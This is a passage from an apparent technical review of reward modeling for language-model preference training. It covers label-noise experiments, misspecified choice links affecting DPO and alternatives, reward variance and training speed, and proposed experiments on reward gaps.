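Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments to compare Bradley–Terry reward models with their own classifiers, which are trained on individual responses rather than pairs. They used six language models of two to eight billion parameters, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. A large reward model supplied the labels, 5% to 38% of which were wrong, and also scored the results.

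The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as more labels were wrong, though the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

Sun and colleagues used best-of-500 as the optimizer in all these runs because it is stable and reusable, and reinforcement learning for every run would have taken too much compute. But best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the experiments don't test whether either method gets the gaps between scores right. They are good evidence about which method finds the top responses, but the two methods could rank differently with a KL-regularized policy.

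The same experiments also tested comparisons between responses to different prompts. These improved the reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in reward and labelers therefore make fewer mistakes. In one of Sun and colleagues' calculations, doubling the variance of response quality raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 72.5%. Human labelers may gain less, since it isn't obvious how a person should compare a poem with a program.

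### Training with the wrong choice link

Kallus kept the true reward fixed and varied how labelers turn it into choices. In his experiments, the probability of choosing a response whose reward is higher by $u$ is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u-s)\big) + \tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u+s)\big).$$

At $s = 0$ this is an ordinary logistic link. At $s = 1.5$, a gap of 1 gives a win rate of only 56%, while a gap of 2 gives 94%. A method that assumes a logistic link would convert these win rates into gaps of 0.24 and 2.76, making the second gap more than 11 times the first.

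The first experiment had ten possible responses, a uniform reference policy and 1,000 comparisons, and Kallus repeated it 1,000 times. He compared the resulting policies at a KL of 0.2, so scale errors could not affect the outcome. All methods did well at $s = 0$, and DPO got worse as $s$ grew. OSPO, which estimates the link by a local average, did best at every $s$. PSPO, which fits the best increasing link, did less well than OSPO, but its performance stayed almost constant as $s$ grew. The practical version of RSPO, which relies on a logistic loss, was more robust than DPO for small $s$ but also declined.

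A larger $s$ also flattens the link near zero, so labels on close pairs carry less information, which could explain some of DPO's decline. But PSPO and OSPO trained on the same labels and declined little, so most of DPO's decline probably comes from the wrong link.

The second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts with two responses each. A larger reward model served as the true reward. At a KL of 0.5, the methods again performed similarly under the logistic link, and DPO again fell behind as the link moved away from logistic. This time RSPO was the most stable of the three alternatives, while OSPO and PSPO gave noisy results. Kallus advises reading the figure qualitatively because the experiment had only four repetitions.

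Both experiments show that the wrong link can lower the reward even after $\beta$ is tuned. They do not isolate the effect of the gaps, because the methods also differ in how well they learn the order and how easy they are to optimize.

### Reward variance and training speed

Two reward models that rank responses in the same order can also train a policy at very different speeds. Razin and colleagues trace this to the reward variance, which is how much a reward model's scores vary across the current policy's responses to a prompt. If the likely responses all have nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero, and Razin and colleagues prove that it stays small for a while. The time to gain a given amount of reward grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$, so training takes at least ten times as long when the variance is 1,000 times smaller.

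Rewards that are wrong only in being scaled too small also have low variance, but a developer can fix that by changing $\beta$ and the learning rate. Razin and colleagues therefore put all rewards on a common scale in their experiments. The reward models still differ in how widely they separate the policy's typical responses.

In their main test, they trained Pythia-2.8B, another small language model, and used a separate, larger reward model to supply the true reward. Along with the learned reward models, they built one by hand that shrank the gaps between the true rewards but kept their order. It had perfect accuracy but a reward variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.26 for the true reward and 0.31 to 0.63 for the learned models. Training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on several learned models that ordered only about two thirds of the policy's responses correctly.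 In the first two passes over the data, training on one learned model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself.

After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, and the hand-made one contributes to the negative correlation with accuracy.

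High variance doesn't show that the gaps between rewards are correct, though. Under the reference policy of the running example, the rewards 2, 1.9, 0 have a variance of 0.89, slightly above the 0.84 of the true rewards. Variance predicts how fast a policy will move, but the policy may move toward the wrong responses. In Razin and colleagues' longer runs, true reward leveled off sooner with the learned models and sometimes fell. Policies trained with the more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward with less KL divergence.

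Variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from one language model to another. A developer should therefore measure variance on samples from the specific policy to be trained. This measurement requires no labels.

### Isolating the effect of the gaps

An experiment that measures the effect of losing the gaps between rewards has to keep their order fixed. It could treat a large reward model's scores as the true rewards, apply several increasing transformations to them, and train the same initial policy on each version until it stops improving. It would then compare the policies' expected true reward instead of their win rates, with $\beta$ tuned to give every policy the same KL divergence. Best-of-n provides a control, because it should return the same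 responses for every version.

A second experiment would use gaps from actual losses. It would fit the same network to the same labels, once with the logistic loss and once with the sigmoid loss, keep only pairs of models that agree on nearly all held-out orderings, and train policies as before. A third would stretch the gaps by different factors on different prompts, since no single $\beta$ can correct that across prompts.

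None of the studies described here has run any of these experiments in full. Razin and colleagues hand-made a reward that preserves the order of a known true reward, but they compared policies after equal training time, so the result reflects the speed of training as well as the policy it would eventually reach. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compared one reward model with and without the log-sigmoid transformation at equal KL, but they chose that transformation to improve on the raw reward and measured success by win rates. Kallus's language-model experiment already uses the reward model as the truth and matches the divergence, so running the first experiment would mainly require replacing his different learners with transformed copies of the reward.
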